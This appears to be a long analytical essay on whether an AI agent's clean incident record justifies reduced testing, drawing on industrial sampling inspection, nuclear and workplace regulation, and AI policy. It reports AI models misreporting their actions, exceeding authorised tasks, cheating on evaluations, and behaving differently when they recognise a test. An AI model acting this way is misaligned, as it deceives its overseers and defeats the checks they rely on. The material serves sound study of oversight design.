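### GPT-6.1 Astra

In September 2026, OpenAI shelved GPT-6.1 Astra, a model it had planned to release in October. *OpenAI shelves next-gen GPT-6.1 Astra model release over safety concerns* (Rai, 2026) relays a Wall Street Journal report that the model was more deceptive in internal tests than its predecessor. In some tests it misreported what it had done, and it tended to go beyond its authorized task without checking back. Saachi Jain, OpenAI's head of safety systems, told the Journal that the model "didn't quite meet the bar".

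The public had not yet used the model, so these faults had caused no public incidents. Anyone who judged OpenAI's tests by the incident record would give them no credit for finding the faults. The predecessor's record couldn't have revealed them either, since the problem was worse in the new version. Digital Trends' *OpenAI pulls the plug on GPT-6.1 Astra launch* reports that the model was also better at finishing complex tasks. A customer who tried it for a week might well have preferred it to its predecessor.

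The case doesn't show how much harm the tests prevented. The Free Press Journal's *'More Deceptive Than Predecessor': OpenAI Scraps GPT-6.1 Astra Launch Over Safety Concerns* notes that the model did worse than its predecessor in two safety evaluations, which the Journal didn't name. Without failure rates, outsiders can't estimate how many incidents a release would have caused. Engadget's *OpenAI reportedly cancels GPT-6.1 Astra's release over deceptive behavior* says OpenAI planned to look for the cause and train the same base model to behave correctly.

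By December, the testing company Gray Swan had examined a later model, GPT-6.2 Astra. UA.News' *OpenAI and Anthropic models bypass evaluation systems less often* reports that the model cheated on its assigned task in 0.8% of cases across 25 scenarios, the lowest rate of any model compared. That is encouraging, but cheating to get a high score is a different fault from exceeding permissions.

### Models that recognise a test

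A test is a poor guide to real use if the model recognizes the test and behaves differently. Researchers call the ability to recognize tests *evaluation awareness*. In *EvalDetectBench*, Li, Ochwang'i and colleagues (2026) gave twelve language models 746 transcripts, some from tests and some from real use, and asked which were which. They scored each model by the chance that it would rate a random test transcript as more test-like than a random real one. Guessing would score 0.5, and a perfect judge would score 1. The models scored between 0.76 and 0.89, and the newest model from each of the three large developers scored higher than its predecessors.

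OpenAI's own tests were even easier to recognise. When Williams and colleagues had GPT-5.2 classify transcripts, it labelled as tests at least 98.9% of the transcripts from each group of conventional tests, compared with 5.38% of those from real conversations. It often relied on obvious clues, such as exam-style questions.

Suppose the office agent recognises 80% of the staged passwords as bait and never uses those. Its chance of misusing any one password falls from 30% to 6%, and its chance of getting through all twenty without misuse rises from under 0.1% to 29%. More repetitions would still expose it eventually, unless it recognised every staged password.

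It is less clear whether real models behave like this. *Towards Understanding Specification Gaming in Reasoning Models* (2026) cites an experiment in which Anthropic altered the internal activity of Claude Sonnet 4.5 to suppress signs that it knew it was being tested. In some cases, the model then became more likely to misbehave when testers tempted it. By contrast, *A Calibrated Instrument for Detecting Disposition Drift in Language Models* (2026) cites a study in which models behaved much the same whether or not they said they were being tested. *Evaluation Awareness Is Not One Capability* (2026) concludes that recognising a test and acting on that recognition are only weakly linked, but it examined the effect on behaviour in depth in only one model.

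Awareness of being tested can also make a model look worse than it is. Infobae's *OpenAI admitió que sus modelos de IA detectan cuándo los evalúan* (2026) describes a study by Joy Hsu and Sam Arnesen of six OpenAI models. All six did worse at respecting warnings in a test than in similar situations in real programming work, by 10 to 37 percentage points. When a model correctly guessed what the test was about, it respected the warnings 61% of the time, compared with 23% when it thought the test was about resisting malicious instructions hidden in its material. The researchers caution that they could match tests with real cases only roughly.

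An evaluator can't correct for a model's awareness of being tested by marking down every good result. Anthropic's reviewers, who inspect a model's internal activity, found that awareness of a test had shaped a concrete choice in 43% of audit transcripts for Claude Mythos 5.2, compared with 32% to 36% for three earlier models. In *Anthropic should measure the effect of evaluation awareness*, cheema (2026) objects that Anthropic gives little or no estimate of whether those choices became better or worse, or by how much. *A Calibrated Instrument* reports that an outside evaluator once refused to issue an assessment because the model seemed to have recognised the test.

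Evidence from operation is valuable because the model usually has no test to notice. But operation rarely includes situations where the model might misbehave, such as when it finds an exposed password.

Williams and colleagues tried to combine the two kinds of evidence. They took real conversations with an earlier model, removed the last answer and had the new model write a replacement. The new model took these conversations for tests about as rarely as it did real ones. When the rate of a misbehaviour later changed by at least half, the method had predicted the direction correctly 84% of the time. It would also have revealed the calculator habit before GPT-5.1 came out. For GPT-5.4, it predicted 1.7 cases of that habit per 100,000 conversations, but the real figure was 35.2.

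Like operation, the method is poor at detecting rare harms. Williams and colleagues recommend continuing to run tests designed for catastrophic failures that a simulation of a million conversations would probably miss.

### Whether the tests keep the record clean

The office agent's owner tested every update during the agent's million tasks. Suppose there were 20 updates, each used for 50,000 tasks, and the tests caught one flaw in each of two updates. Either flaw would have caused a serious incident about once in 100,000 tasks. Without the tests, each flaw would have caused half an incident on average, even if the next update happened to remove it. Together, the two flaws would have caused an average of one serious incident in the million tasks, which is ten times the owner's limit.

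A clean incident record looks the same whether the tests caught flaws before release or found none. To tell which happened, the owner has to read the test reports alongside the incident log and estimate what each flaw would have done after release. Tests may also keep some flaws from being introduced, if developers take more care because they expect a test.

A test that has found nothing in 20 updates may still be worth running. By the reasoning behind the rule of three, as many as 14% of updates could have a flaw that it would catch. The test may also be missing flaws, which an engineer can check by putting known flaws into copies of the agent. If the test catches 18 out of 20, its clean results on the real updates are reassuring. If it catches two, the owner should replace it and shouldn't count its clean results as evidence that the agent is safe.

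### What a test is worth

The owner should keep a test if

chance of a flaw × chance that the test finds it × loss averted > cost of the test

A clean record mainly lowers the first factor. Suppose the owner starts with a 10% chance that the agent has a certain flaw, and that an agent without the flaw never causes this kind of incident. If the flaw causes an incident with probability r per task, the chance that the agent has it after n clean tasks is about

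0.1 × e^(−rn) / (0.1 × e^(−rn) + 0.9)

How far this falls depends on how often the flaw would have shown itself:

| How often the flaw causes an incident | Chance of the flaw after 1 million clean tasks | Clean tasks needed to reduce the chance to 5% |
|---|---|---|
| Once in 100,000 tasks | 0.0005% | 75,000 |
| Once in 1 million | 3.9% | 750,000 |
| Once in 10 million | 9.1% | 7.5 million |
| Once in 100 million | 9.9% | 75 million |

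Suppose the owner has two tests, each of which costs $3,000 and has a 50% chance of finding the flaw it looks for. One looks for a flaw that loses $10,000 once in a million tasks, and the other for a flaw that loses $1 million once in 100 million. Either flaw would cost $100,000 on average over the agent's next 10 million tasks. Before the agent started work, there was a 10% chance that it had each flaw, so each test was worth 10% × 50% × $100,000, or $5,000, which is more than the test cost.

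The two flaws were equally likely at the start and equally expensive on average. After a million clean tasks, the test for the frequent flaw is worth about $2,000 and the test for the rare one about $4,950, so the owner can drop the first test but should keep the second.

The case for dropping the first test is even stronger if the owner would notice the first $10,000 loss and repair the flaw, because the test would then prevent one loss instead of ten. But if only one such loss in five reaches the record, the chance of the frequent flaw is still 8.3% after the million clean tasks. The test is then worth about $4,200, and the owner should keep it.

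These results are only as reliable as the owner's guesses. If the test for the rare flaw finds it 25% of the time instead of 50%, the test's value falls to about $2,500, less than its $3,000 cost. Few owners have measured how often their tests find flaws, which is another reason to try tests on agents with known flaws.

### What tests cost

The $3,000 covers only the testers' work. Testing also delays improvements. If an update would stop an error that loses $2,000 a week, delaying the update by three weeks costs $6,000.

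False alarms cause some delays. Suppose the test for the rare flaw wrongly fails a sound agent 5% of the time, and each false alarm costs $40,000 in lost work and investigation. That adds about $1,800 to the expected cost of the test.

Tests can also cause harm themselves. AI companies' agents have broken into real organisations during evaluations. Williams and colleagues note that, for agents that use tools, a simulated environment may be unrealistic, but an unreleased model with access to live systems may cause the harm the test is meant to predict. They had some success using a second language model to imitate the tools' replies, especially when it could consult the original files and past replies. Another model could then tell real from simulated sessions only about half the time, no better than guessing.

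If the office agent's test has a 1 in 1,000 chance of sending a real payment of $200,000, that adds another $200 in expected cost. The total is then just over $5,000, slightly more than the test is worth. Rather than drop the test, the owner would do better to disconnect the test copy from the bank, which removes the $200 and makes the test worthwhile. When the margin is this thin, a small cost can change the decision, so an owner who counts only the testers' wages will sometimes keep a test that costs more than it is worth.

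### When to test most

The calculation so far concerns a single test. *Closed-Loop Policies for Operational Tests of Safety-Critical Systems* (Morton, Wheeler and Kochenderfer, 2017) examines how a manufacturer should spread its testing over several quarters as results come in. In their model, a "test" is a fixed amount of real operation, such as a distance driven on public roads, in which hazardous events can happen.

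The manufacturer starts with a belief about λ, the average number of hazardous events per test. The belief is a gamma distribution, a curve with two parameters, α and β, and a mean of α/β. After k hazardous events in n tests, the new parameters are

α + k and β + n

The manufacturer succeeds once it is, say, 95% confident that λ is below a reference rate. If one "test" is 10 million of the office agent's tasks, the reference rate is the owner's limit, and the starting belief has α = 1 and β close to 0, the manufacturer needs three tests without an incident. That is 30 million tasks, the same number that the rule of three requires.

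Every quarter, the manufacturer chooses how many tests to run. It receives a reward of η for reaching the required confidence and a penalty of 1 − η for each hazardous event before then, where η is between 0 and 1. Morton and colleagues start from the last quarter and work backwards to find the best choice for every possible record.

The best policy is to test most when the observed rate of hazardous events is low but the manufacturer has run too few tests to show that the system is safe. Further tests then have a good chance of settling whether it is safe and will probably cause little harm. Once tests have shown that the system is safe, there is no reason in the model to continue. If the observed rate is already above the reference rate, more tests will mostly produce more hazardous events. In that case, a manufacturer with only one quarter left should test only if success is worth at least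 1,800 times as much as avoiding one event, at 95% confidence.

The office agent has had no serious incidents, but it has completed only a thirtieth of the required tasks. Under the model, an agent in this position needs the most testing, yet the manager proposes to reduce it.

The model is a limited guide to that decision. It leaves out the cost of running tests, and it optimizes for the manufacturer's goal of winning confidence in its product, so the resulting policy isn't necessarily the best one for the public. Its tests are also samples of ordinary operation. For an agent already at work, the closest equivalent is monitoring its ordinary work more closely, so the model can't be used to determine how many forged invoices an engineer should plant.

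Morton and colleagues also examine evidence from outside the tests, such as simulations or data from a similar system. Strong evidence that the rate is well below the reference rate reduces the testing required. But uncertain evidence that it is only slightly below can increase the testing required, because it gives weight to the possibility that the true rate is above the reference.

### How people misread success

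People often reduce their precautions simply because things have gone well. Before the Challenger accident, the space shuttle had flown 24 times without losing a crew. On several of those flights, hot gas had eroded the rubber O-rings that sealed the joints of the booster rockets, although the design allowed for no erosion. Because the erosion had reached at most a third of an O-ring's radius, NASA claimed a safety factor of three. Richard Feynman replied, in his appendix to the accident report, that a bridge whose beam has cracked a third of the way through has no safety factor, because the beam was not supposed to crack. He compared relying on earlier flights to playing Russian roulette and taking comfort from surviving the first shot.

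Feynman also reported that estimates of the chance of losing a shuttle ranged from about 1 in 100, among working engineers, to 1 in 100,000, among managers. Twenty-four successful flights gave little evidence about which estimate was right, because the shuttle had a 79% chance of completing them all safely at the engineers' rate and was almost certain to do so at the managers' rate.

A simple test had been more informative. In 1985 the boosters' manufacturer, Thiokol, squeezed an O-ring between two plates and then moved the plates apart, roughly as the joint moves at ignition. At 100 °F the ring stayed in contact with the metal. At 75 °F it lost contact for 2.4 seconds. At 50 °F it still hadn't regained contact after ten minutes, when the engineers ended the test. Challenger took off at an air temperature of about 36 °F, colder than any earlier launch. The evening before, Thiokol's engineers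 had argued against launching, but their managers overruled them.

In *The Challenger Launch Decision* (1996), the sociologist Diane Vaughan studied how NASA had come to accept the erosion. She calls this process the *normalization of deviance*. Engineers found damage that the design did not allow for, analysed it, judged it acceptable and flew again. When the flight succeeded, they treated that amount of damage as normal and judged the next, slightly worse case against it. Vaughan argues that they mostly followed NASA's procedures and did not knowingly gamble with lives. If she is right, an owner can't prevent the same drift just by requiring a review of every anomaly. The reviewers also have to compare each anomaly with the original standard. If the office agent opens a payroll file that it has no reason to read, they have to check whether it had permission, even if ten earlier cases had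 no consequences.

In one experiment from Robin Dillon and Catherine Tinsley's *How Near-Misses Influence Decision Making Under Risk* (2008), students, NASA staff and contractors judged the manager of an unmanned spacecraft project, who had skipped an investigation of a possible design flaw. Everyone read about the same decisions, but with one of three endings: the mission succeeded, the flaw caused a problem that was harmless only because of a lucky alignment with the sun, or the spacecraft was lost. Participants rated the manager about as highly after the near-miss as after the success, and far lower after the loss.

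In another experiment, participants drove a simulated Mars rover and had to decide whether to keep going when a storm might wreck it. Some learned that the rover had already come through similar storms undamaged. Both groups knew the stated probability of damage, but the history made the storm feel less dangerous to those who knew it, and they were more willing to drive on.

Participants in these experiments made decisions about imaginary spacecraft, with little at stake. Still, the experiments suggest a remedy, which Tinsley, Dillon and Matthew Cronin explored in 2012 with scenarios such as hurricanes. People became less inclined to protect themselves when they heard only that earlier storms had done no damage, and more inclined when a near miss made it obvious how close the damage had come.

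The rover's drivers already knew the probability, so they had no reason to revise it. The office agent's owner doesn't know the probabilities and can learn from a near miss. When the agent approved forty forged invoices and the bank blocked all forty transfers, the owner got much stronger evidence that the agent accepts forgeries than that the bank stops them. The evidence about the bank was modest because it could still miss up to about 7% of such transfers.

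## How other industries let a good record earn lighter inspection

The office agent's owner could decide about testing case by case or adopt a *switching rule*, which sets in advance what record earns lighter inspection and what event restores full inspection. Factories have used such rules since the 1940s, and several regulators have their own versions. In a factory, "inspection" means checking individual products, so the closest equivalent for the office agent is having a clerk check its finished tasks.

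### Dodge's plan for a production line

Harold Dodge, an engineer at Bell Telephone Laboratories, published the first plan of this kind for continuous production in *A Sampling Inspection Plan for Continuous Production* (1943). It works as follows:

1. The inspector checks every unit until i units in a row are good. *A Criterion to Limit Inspection Effort in Continuous Sampling Plans* (1958) calls i the "clearing number".
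2. The inspector then checks only a fraction f of the units, chosen at random.
3. As soon as one of these turns out to be defective, the inspector goes back to checking every unit.

Let p be the probability that a unit is defective. The full checking then lasts, on average,

[1 − (1 − p)^i] / [p × (1 − p)^i] units

and the sampling that follows lasts 1/(f × p) units. Dividing the units checked in both phases by all the units produced gives the average share inspected:

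F = f / [f + (1 − f) × (1 − p)^i]

Suppose a clerk uses the plan on the office agent's edits to customer records, with i = 100 and f = 10%, and corrects every error found:

| Edits that are wrong | Edits the clerk checks | Edits still wrong afterwards |
|---|---|---|
| 0.1% | 11% | 0.09% |
| 1% | 23% | 0.77% |
| 2% | 46% | 1.09% |
| 5% | 95% | 0.25% |

The clerk checks more when the agent makes more errors, even though nobody has to know the error rate. Whatever the rate, no more than about 1.1% of the edits stay wrong on average. Mikami (1956) explains in *On a Multi-Level Sampling Inspection Plan for Continuous Production* that Dodge's plan is meant to set such a ceiling. The averages take a fairly long run to settle. In Mayureesawan's simulations, the formulas were very good approximations for production lines of at least 2,000 units.

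The 1.1% ceiling assumes that every edit has the same chance of being wrong and that errors are independent. Derman, Johns and Lieberman call this condition statistical control in *Continuous Sampling Procedures Without Control*. Lieberman (1953) proved in *A Note on Dodge's Continuous Inspection Plan* that the plan still guarantees a ceiling without this assumption, but a higher one, about 8% in the clerk's case. To reach it, a supplier would produce only good units while the inspector checks everything and only bad ones during sampling. On average, nine bad units would get through before the inspector caught one, and the supplier would then need 100 good units to return to sampling, so 9 of every 110 units would be bad and undetected. A worn machine tool wouldn't follow this pattern, but a dishonest supplier might, and so might an AI model that recognises when someone is checking it.

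### The international standard for batches

Many factories inspect goods in batches. In *acceptance sampling*, an inspector checks a random sample from each batch and accepts or rejects the whole batch based on the result. The best-known rules for this are in ISO 2859-1, a standard from the International Organization for Standardization (ISO). NIST, the US measurement institute, traces them to an American military standard that ISO adopted with minor changes in 1974.

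IFS's *Acceptance Sampling*, a manual for factory software, gives an example under the 1999 edition. The inspector takes 125 items from each batch and accepts the batch if no more than two are defective. The supplier aims to keep defects at or below 0.65% and needs 30 points to earn reduced inspection. A batch earns three points if it would also have passed under the next stricter limit, which here allows only one defective item. Any other result resets the score to zero. Ten qualifying batches in a row are therefore enough if production is steady and the responsible authority approves.

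This rule distinguishes good suppliers from bad ones very well. If 0.1% of a supplier's items are defective, it has a 93% chance of scoring 30 points in its first ten batches. At 0.65% the chance is 11%, and at 2% it is about 1 in 300,000.

A supplier needs at least ten good batches to qualify for reduced inspection, in which the inspector takes 50 items from each batch instead of 125. One rejected batch, or an interruption to steady production, brings back normal inspection. If the inspector rejects two out of five or fewer consecutive batches, tightened inspection begins and lasts until five consecutive batches pass. If five batches fail during tightened inspection, the inspector stops accepting goods until the supplier has corrected the problem.

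The U.S. Department of Defense's *Sampling Procedures and Tables for Inspection by Attributes* (1989), the last edition of the military standard, applies the switching rules to each class of defect separately, so a good record on scratched paint doesn't reduce the checks for faulty brakes. ISO's *Sampling procedures for inspection by attributes* (2026), the current edition of ISO 2859-1, also treats each producer and each production process separately. For the office agent, the nearest equivalent would be to return to normal inspection if the vendor replaced the agent's language model.

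The 2026 edition adds *skip-lot* inspection, in which the inspector accepts some randomly chosen batches without checking them. Under a related standard, ISO's *Sampling procedures for inspection by attributes* (2005), skip-lot inspection is meant for high-quality products from a supplier that also has a satisfactory quality assurance system. Good results alone don't qualify a supplier, because the customer also wants to know why they were good.

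### Where the switching rules stop working

These rules can handle the office agent's typing errors but not its serious incidents, which are far too rare. Suppose an inspector uses Dodge's plan with i = 1,000 and f = 10%. A process that fails once per million units has a 99.9% chance of producing 1,000 units in a row without a failure. A process that fails once per 10,000 units, a hundred times as often, still has a 90% chance. The count restarts after a failure, and the worse process needs only about 1,050 units on average to qualify, compared with about 1,000 for the better one. The inspector ends up checking 10.9% of the worse process's units and 10.0% of the better one's.

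A clearing number in the millions would separate an agent at the owner's limit from one ten times worse. With i = 2,300,000, the first would qualify at the first attempt 79% of the time and the second only 10% of the time, but the clerk would have to examine more than twice as many tasks as the agent has ever completed. The U.S. Department of Defense states that its plans suit target defect rates of 0.01% or higher, not rates measured in parts per million. The owner's limit is a thousand times lower than 0.01%.

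Dodge's plan also lets some defects reach the customer. While the inspector checks one unit in ten, an average of nine defects go undetected before the inspector finds one and returns to full checking. That is a nuisance if the defects are wrong telephone numbers in a customer database, but nine misdirected payments of $200,000 cost $1.8 million. The 1963 edition of the military standard made an exception for critical defects, which could endanger people. It reserved the right to inspect every unit for them and to reject a batch as soon as one was found.

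Finally, the inspector has to recognise defects. Suppose 2% of the office agent's edits are wrong and the clerk overlooks half of the errors. The overlooked errors make the error rate look like 1%, so under the plan the clerk checks only 23% of the edits instead of 46%. About 1.8% of the edits then stay wrong, well above the supposed ceiling of 1.1%.

### Nuclear plants, workplaces and drug factories

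Some regulators do let a good record reduce inspection where failures can kill people. Three schemes in the United States work like this:

| Scheme | What earns lighter inspection | What always remains | What brings more inspection |
|---|---|---|---|
| Reactor Oversight Process, Nuclear Regulatory Commission | All performance measures and inspection findings in the lowest-risk category | A baseline of inspection at every plant | One result above the lowest category |
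| Voluntary Protection Programs, Occupational Safety and Health Administration | A safety programme that passes an on-site review, and injury rates below the industry's average | Inspections after deaths, serious accidents and workers' complaints | Loss of the programme's approval |
| Risk-based scheduling, Food and Drug Administration | A good compliance history and lower-risk products | Manufacturing rules, including tests of each batch | Recalls, bad inspection results or a long gap since the last visit |

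The Nuclear Regulatory Commission (NRC) introduced its scheme in 2000 and describes it in a guide, *Reactor Oversight Process*. The NRC grades each result, from best to worst, as green, white, yellow or red. An inspection finding is green if the fault raises the yearly chance of damage to the reactor core by less than one in a million. A plant's shutdown measure turns from green to white if the plant has more than three unplanned emergency shutdowns per 7,000 hours of operation. One white result triggers an extra inspection, and worse results lead to broader inspections or an order to shut down. The NRC counts smaller events, which happen often enough to reveal a decline, instead of waiting for meltdowns. Even a plant with only green results gets the baseline inspection.

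A baseline level of inspection doesn't help if inspectors look less carefully at a plant they trust. In March 2002, workers at the Davis-Besse nuclear plant in Ohio discovered that leaking boric acid had eaten a pineapple-sized hole in the steel lid of the reactor vessel, leaving less than a third of an inch of stainless steel to hold back the high-pressure coolant. The plant's record had stayed clean while the hole grew because there had been no accident. The US Government Accountability Office, which audits federal agencies for Congress, found in *Nuclear Regulation* (2004) that the Nuclear Regulatory Commission had considered the plant's owner a good performer and had therefore carried out fewer inspections and asked fewer questions. Inspectors based at the plant had seen acid deposits but hadn't understood what they could mean.

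The Occupational Safety and Health Administration (OSHA) has run its Voluntary Protection Programs since 1982. Employers apply, and if OSHA approves a workplace after a site visit, it exempts that workplace from routine inspections. The employer must submit a yearly review of its own safety programme, and OSHA reassesses the best-rated workplaces every three to five years. In *OSHA's Voluntary Protection Programs* (2009), the Government Accountability Office found that OSHA's controls were too weak to ensure that only qualified workplaces took part. Some had kept their status after workers died there. A rule for restoring inspections is of little use if the regulator is reluctant to apply it, as it may be after publicly praising a workplace.

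Until 2012, the law required the Food and Drug Administration (FDA) to inspect drug factories in the United States every two years. Congress then replaced the fixed interval with a schedule based on risk. The FDA considers a factory's compliance history, its recalls, the inherent danger of its products and whether anyone has inspected it in the past four years. A good history therefore lowers a factory's priority for inspection, but a long gap between inspections raises it again.

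The drug rules also treat inspection and testing separately. A factory with an excellent history may see government inspectors less often, but it still has to test each batch of medicine before releasing it. The manager's proposal would reduce the office agent's safety tests themselves, which is like a drug company asking to stop testing some batches because no patient has complained.

### What inspection does for safety

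If inspections achieved nothing, an owner or regulator could cut them whatever the record. Their effect is hard to measure because inspectors usually go where something has just gone wrong. A factory that has had an unusually bad year will probably have a better one next year even if nobody visits, so simply comparing injuries before and after inspections makes them look more effective than they are. Comparing inspected workplaces with others makes inspections look less effective than they are, because the inspected workplaces were often more dangerous to begin with.

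David Levine, Michael Toffel and Matthew Johnson avoided both problems in *Randomized Government Safety Inspections Reduce Worker Injuries with No Detectable Job Loss* (2012). California's workplace safety agency chose some of the workplaces it inspected at random from lists of employers in dangerous industries. The researchers compared 409 workplaces that the agency inspected between 1996 and 2006 with 409 similar ones that were eligible but weren't picked. Inspections reduced the rate of injuries by 9.4% and the cost of injury claims by 26%. The study found no sign that inspections reduced employment, sales or the firms' chances of survival.

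This is strong evidence that inspection can prevent harm and so help keep a record clean. The total effect of inspection is probably larger than the study found, because workplaces in the comparison group also knew that an inspector might come. The study is weaker evidence about very rare disasters, since it measured ordinary injuries. Workplace inspectors also have a more direct remedy than people who test language models, because they can order a guard for a dangerous saw.

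A later study by Johnson, Levine and Toffel, *Improving Regulatory Effectiveness through Better Targeting* (2023), used random assignments in a national OSHA programme and found that each inspection prevented an average of 2.4 serious injuries over the next five years, a 9% reduction. It also estimated that OSHA could have prevented about twice as many injuries with the same number of inspections by choosing workplaces better. This supports part of the manager's case, because inspecting everyone equally wastes effort and a workplace's record can help show where an inspector would do the most good.

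More inspection doesn't always help much. For *The Value of Regulatory Discretion* (2018), Esther Duflo, Michael Greenstone and colleagues worked with an environmental regulator in India that doubled its inspections at some factories, chosen at random. Those factories complied with the pollution rules only slightly more often. The regulator already used its own information to send inspectors to the worst polluters, and by the study's estimate, these targeted visits cut pollution about three times as much as the same number of random ones. An owner with good information about where the office agent is weak should therefore aim most of its tests there.

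### Why some checks should be random

Good information can run out when people know how to avoid a check. Suppose the office agent's vendor can save $10,000 a month by neglecting a precaution, and would lose $200,000 if an inspector found out. Assuming that any inspection would reveal the neglect, the vendor saves money by neglecting the precaution unless

monthly chance of inspection × loss if caught > monthly saving

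which here means a chance of more than 5%. If the customer promises to stop inspecting after a clean year, the chance falls to zero and no penalty is large enough to deter the vendor. The promise may produce excellent behaviour for twelve months, but it gives the vendor no reason to continue.

The threat of losing a privilege can partly replace a fine. If the vendor would also face two years of full inspection at $5,000 a month, being caught would cost it $320,000, and a monthly chance of detection of just over 3% would be enough to deter it. Winston Harrington modelled this kind of scheme in *Enforcement Leverage When Penalties Are Restricted* (1988), with a regulator that inspects firms with good records rarely and firms with bad records often. Firms in his model comply more than the small fines alone would suggest. But some do best by breaking the rules while they are lightly inspected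 and obeying them while they are inspected often, so being in the lightly inspected group doesn't show that a firm is currently complying.

ISO's *Sampling procedures for inspection by attributes* (1999) is likewise meant to influence suppliers as well as measure them. It offers reduced inspection as an incentive, and its stated purpose includes putting "economic and psychological pressure" on suppliers by rejecting batches, a pressure that lasts only while some inspection continues.

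In *Monitoring Corruption* (2007), Benjamin Olken tested the effect of guaranteed audits on road-building projects in more than 600 Indonesian villages. Normally, a village had about a 4% chance of a government audit. Officials told some villages before construction began that an audit was certain, and that expectation reduced the share of spending that went missing by about 8 percentage points.

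The threat of inspection is weaker when its timing is predictable. Many official air-quality monitors in the United States took samples only once every six days, on dates the authorities published in advance. In *Unwatched Pollution* (2021), Eric Zou compared satellite measurements for monitored and unmonitored days and found that the air was dirtier on unmonitored days, apparently because some polluters cut their emissions when the monitors were on. A random schedule with the same number of samples would have cost little more and been harder to exploit.

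The office agent's owner could keep its best-designed tests for known weaknesses and add surprise checks on a small random share of ordinary tasks. The vendor couldn't prepare for those checks, and the agent would be less likely to recognise them as tests. The checks could reveal that the agent's ordinary work had got worse, but they wouldn't measure the rate of serious incidents.

### What the schemes have in common

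Each of these schemes bases lighter inspection on information available long before a catastrophe, not just on the absence of one. Dodge's inspector needs a run of good units that somebody has examined. The NRC looks at shutdowns and small faults, and OSHA looks at everyday injuries and visits the workplace.

The relief is also limited and reversible. An inspector under Dodge's plan keeps checking a fraction of the units, every nuclear plant still gets its baseline inspection, and OSHA still visits an approved workplace if a worker dies. The factory rules make relief easier to lose than to gain, which is sensible when relaxing inspection by mistake does more harm than some unnecessary checks.

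Someone other than the producer usually has to approve the lighter inspection. ISO's rules require the responsible authority's approval even when the supplier has all 30 points, and OSHA sends its own team. This matters for the office agent because the manager who wants to test less may also be the one whose budget pays for the tests.

The manager's proposal has none of these protections so far. It relies on an absence of serious incidents, with no minimum level of testing and no trigger for restoring the old level. Adding both would make the proposal safer, but the trigger would have to be something more frequent than a serious incident, such as a forged invoice that the agent approved and the bank blocked.

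## Proportionate oversight in AI regulation and company policy

Inspection schemes in other industries are based on *proportionate oversight*, the principle that the burden of testing and inspection should match the risk. Few people in the debate over AI regulation reject this principle, but participants disagree about how to judge the risk, particularly whether an absence of past harm should count.

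### The case for matching oversight to risk

The businessman Philip Hampton made an influential case for the principle in *Reducing Administrative Burdens* (2005), a review for the UK Treasury. British regulators then carried out at least three million inspections a year. Hampton thought no inspection should take place without a reason, and estimated that regulators could cut the number by up to a third if they concentrated on the businesses that posed the most risk. A business with a good record would face fewer inspections. But he also wanted regulators to consider potential future risk as well as past performance, and to always carry out some random inspections. By his standards, the office agent's million clean tasks would count in its favour, but regulators would also consider the risk from its access to a bank account.

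Ian Ayres and John Braithwaite's *Responsive Regulation* (1992) argues that regulators should start with persuasion. If a company doesn't comply, the regulator moves up a pyramid of warnings, fines and finally the loss of a licence, and moves back down when the company improves. The threat of harsher penalties makes persuasion more effective, and starting with persuasion lets the regulator save its effort for companies that resist. The book also describes *enforced self-regulation*, in which each company writes its own rules and the regulator approves them and punishes violations.

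The pyramid works only if the regulator can see misconduct and has time to respond to it. Robert Baldwin and Julia Black point out in *Really Responsive Regulation* (2008) that climbing the pyramid step by step may not be feasible when the risk is catastrophic. The regulator may then have to start near the top.

In *No to laissez-faire on AI, yes to a light touch*, Dean Ball, who helped draft the Trump administration's AI Action Plan and now works at OpenAI, argues for a middle course between laissez-faire and licensing. He is responding to Anthropic's decision in 2026 to withhold Mythos, a model the company considered too good at hacking for general release. Ball wants developers to be open about the most serious risks, and government agencies to test models for dangers to national security. Private organisations would carry out audit-like inspections to check companies' claims about their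 safeguards. He opposes licensing because no single body could cover such a wide range of risks, and because a licensing body would attract political pressure and hold too much power.

Ball also argues in *What Should Be Done*, a June 2026 essay in his newsletter Hyperdimensional, that developers can learn what good safety practice looks like only from large-scale use by real people. Delay is expensive too, because a developer recovers much of a model's cost in the first few months after release, before competitors catch up.

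These are good reasons to release a model in stages and watch it closely, but they don't support the manager's proposal. Ball's network of inspectors would mean more outside checking than most developers have had, and he doesn't rely on an absence of incidents. He concluded from what Mythos could do, before it had caused any disaster, that a hands-off approach was unlikely to work.

The weak point of private verification is that auditors may depend on the companies they audit. Hatheway (2026) notes in *The White House Wants to Vet AI Models* that AI companies control much of the data and computing power that auditors need, and that even METR receives computing credits from the laboratories it works with. She also argues that a review without consequences isn't meaningful oversight. An auditor who finds that the office agent pays forged invoices has achieved little if the owner may ignore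 the finding.

### The case against waiting for harm

A regulator who waits for harm before responding can limit a series of small losses, but not a single large one. Suppose one flaw would cause ten losses of $10,000 over a year, and another would cause a single loss of $100,000. If the regulator orders a repair after the first recorded loss, the first flaw costs only $10,000, but the second still costs $100,000. If the single loss is a thousand deaths, stricter oversight afterward cannot make up for it. Nick Bostrom argues in *Existential Risks* (2002) that trial and error is unworkable for disasters that could end humanity, because nobody would be left to learn from the error.

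This argument shows that a clean record can't settle the question, but not how much precaution is enough. Cass Sunstein objects in *Laws of Fear* (2005) that a strong precautionary principle rules out every option, since regulation has risks too. For example, people may die if regulation delays an AI system that would have found a new medicine. A regulator therefore still needs to estimate how likely the disaster is, using something other than a count of past disasters.

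The first *International AI Safety Report* (January 2025), chaired by Yoshua Bengio, describes an *evidence dilemma* for governments. Measures taken early, on limited evidence, may prove ineffective or unnecessary, but waiting for stronger evidence may leave society unprepared for a sudden advance in AI. The report mentions some ways to ease the dilemma, including early-warning systems, rules that trigger particular safeguards when new evidence of danger appears, and requirements that developers provide evidence of safety before releasing a model.

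Casper, Krueger and Hadfield-Menell (2025), in *Pitfalls of Evidence-Based AI Policy*, argue that demanding too much evidence before acting makes evidence harder to get. They quote Gavin Newsom, the governor of California, who vetoed an AI safety bill in 2024 and insisted that regulation rest on "empirical evidence and science". In their view, the existing evidence leaves out some problems systematically:

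- Companies choose what to disclose. After Microsoft's Bing Chat threatened users in February 2023, Microsoft never published a report on the causes.
- Researchers can measure some harms far more easily than others. They can readily catch a language model making openly hostile remarks about a group, but subtler bias often survives the training that removes those remarks.
- Harms without precedent leave no record at all until the first one happens.
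- Much of the research comes from the companies that regulation would affect, or from academics whom those companies have funded or employed.

Casper and colleagues distinguish two kinds of rule. *Substantive regulation* limits what developers may do with AI systems, for example by banning a use. *Process regulation* limits how they do it, for example by requiring them to assess risks, document the results and report incidents. A lack of evidence can justify postponing substantive rules, but it is a reason to adopt process rules, because these produce the missing evidence. The paper lists fifteen process rules, including registration of advanced models, risk assessments by outsiders, monitoring after release and protection for whistleblowers.

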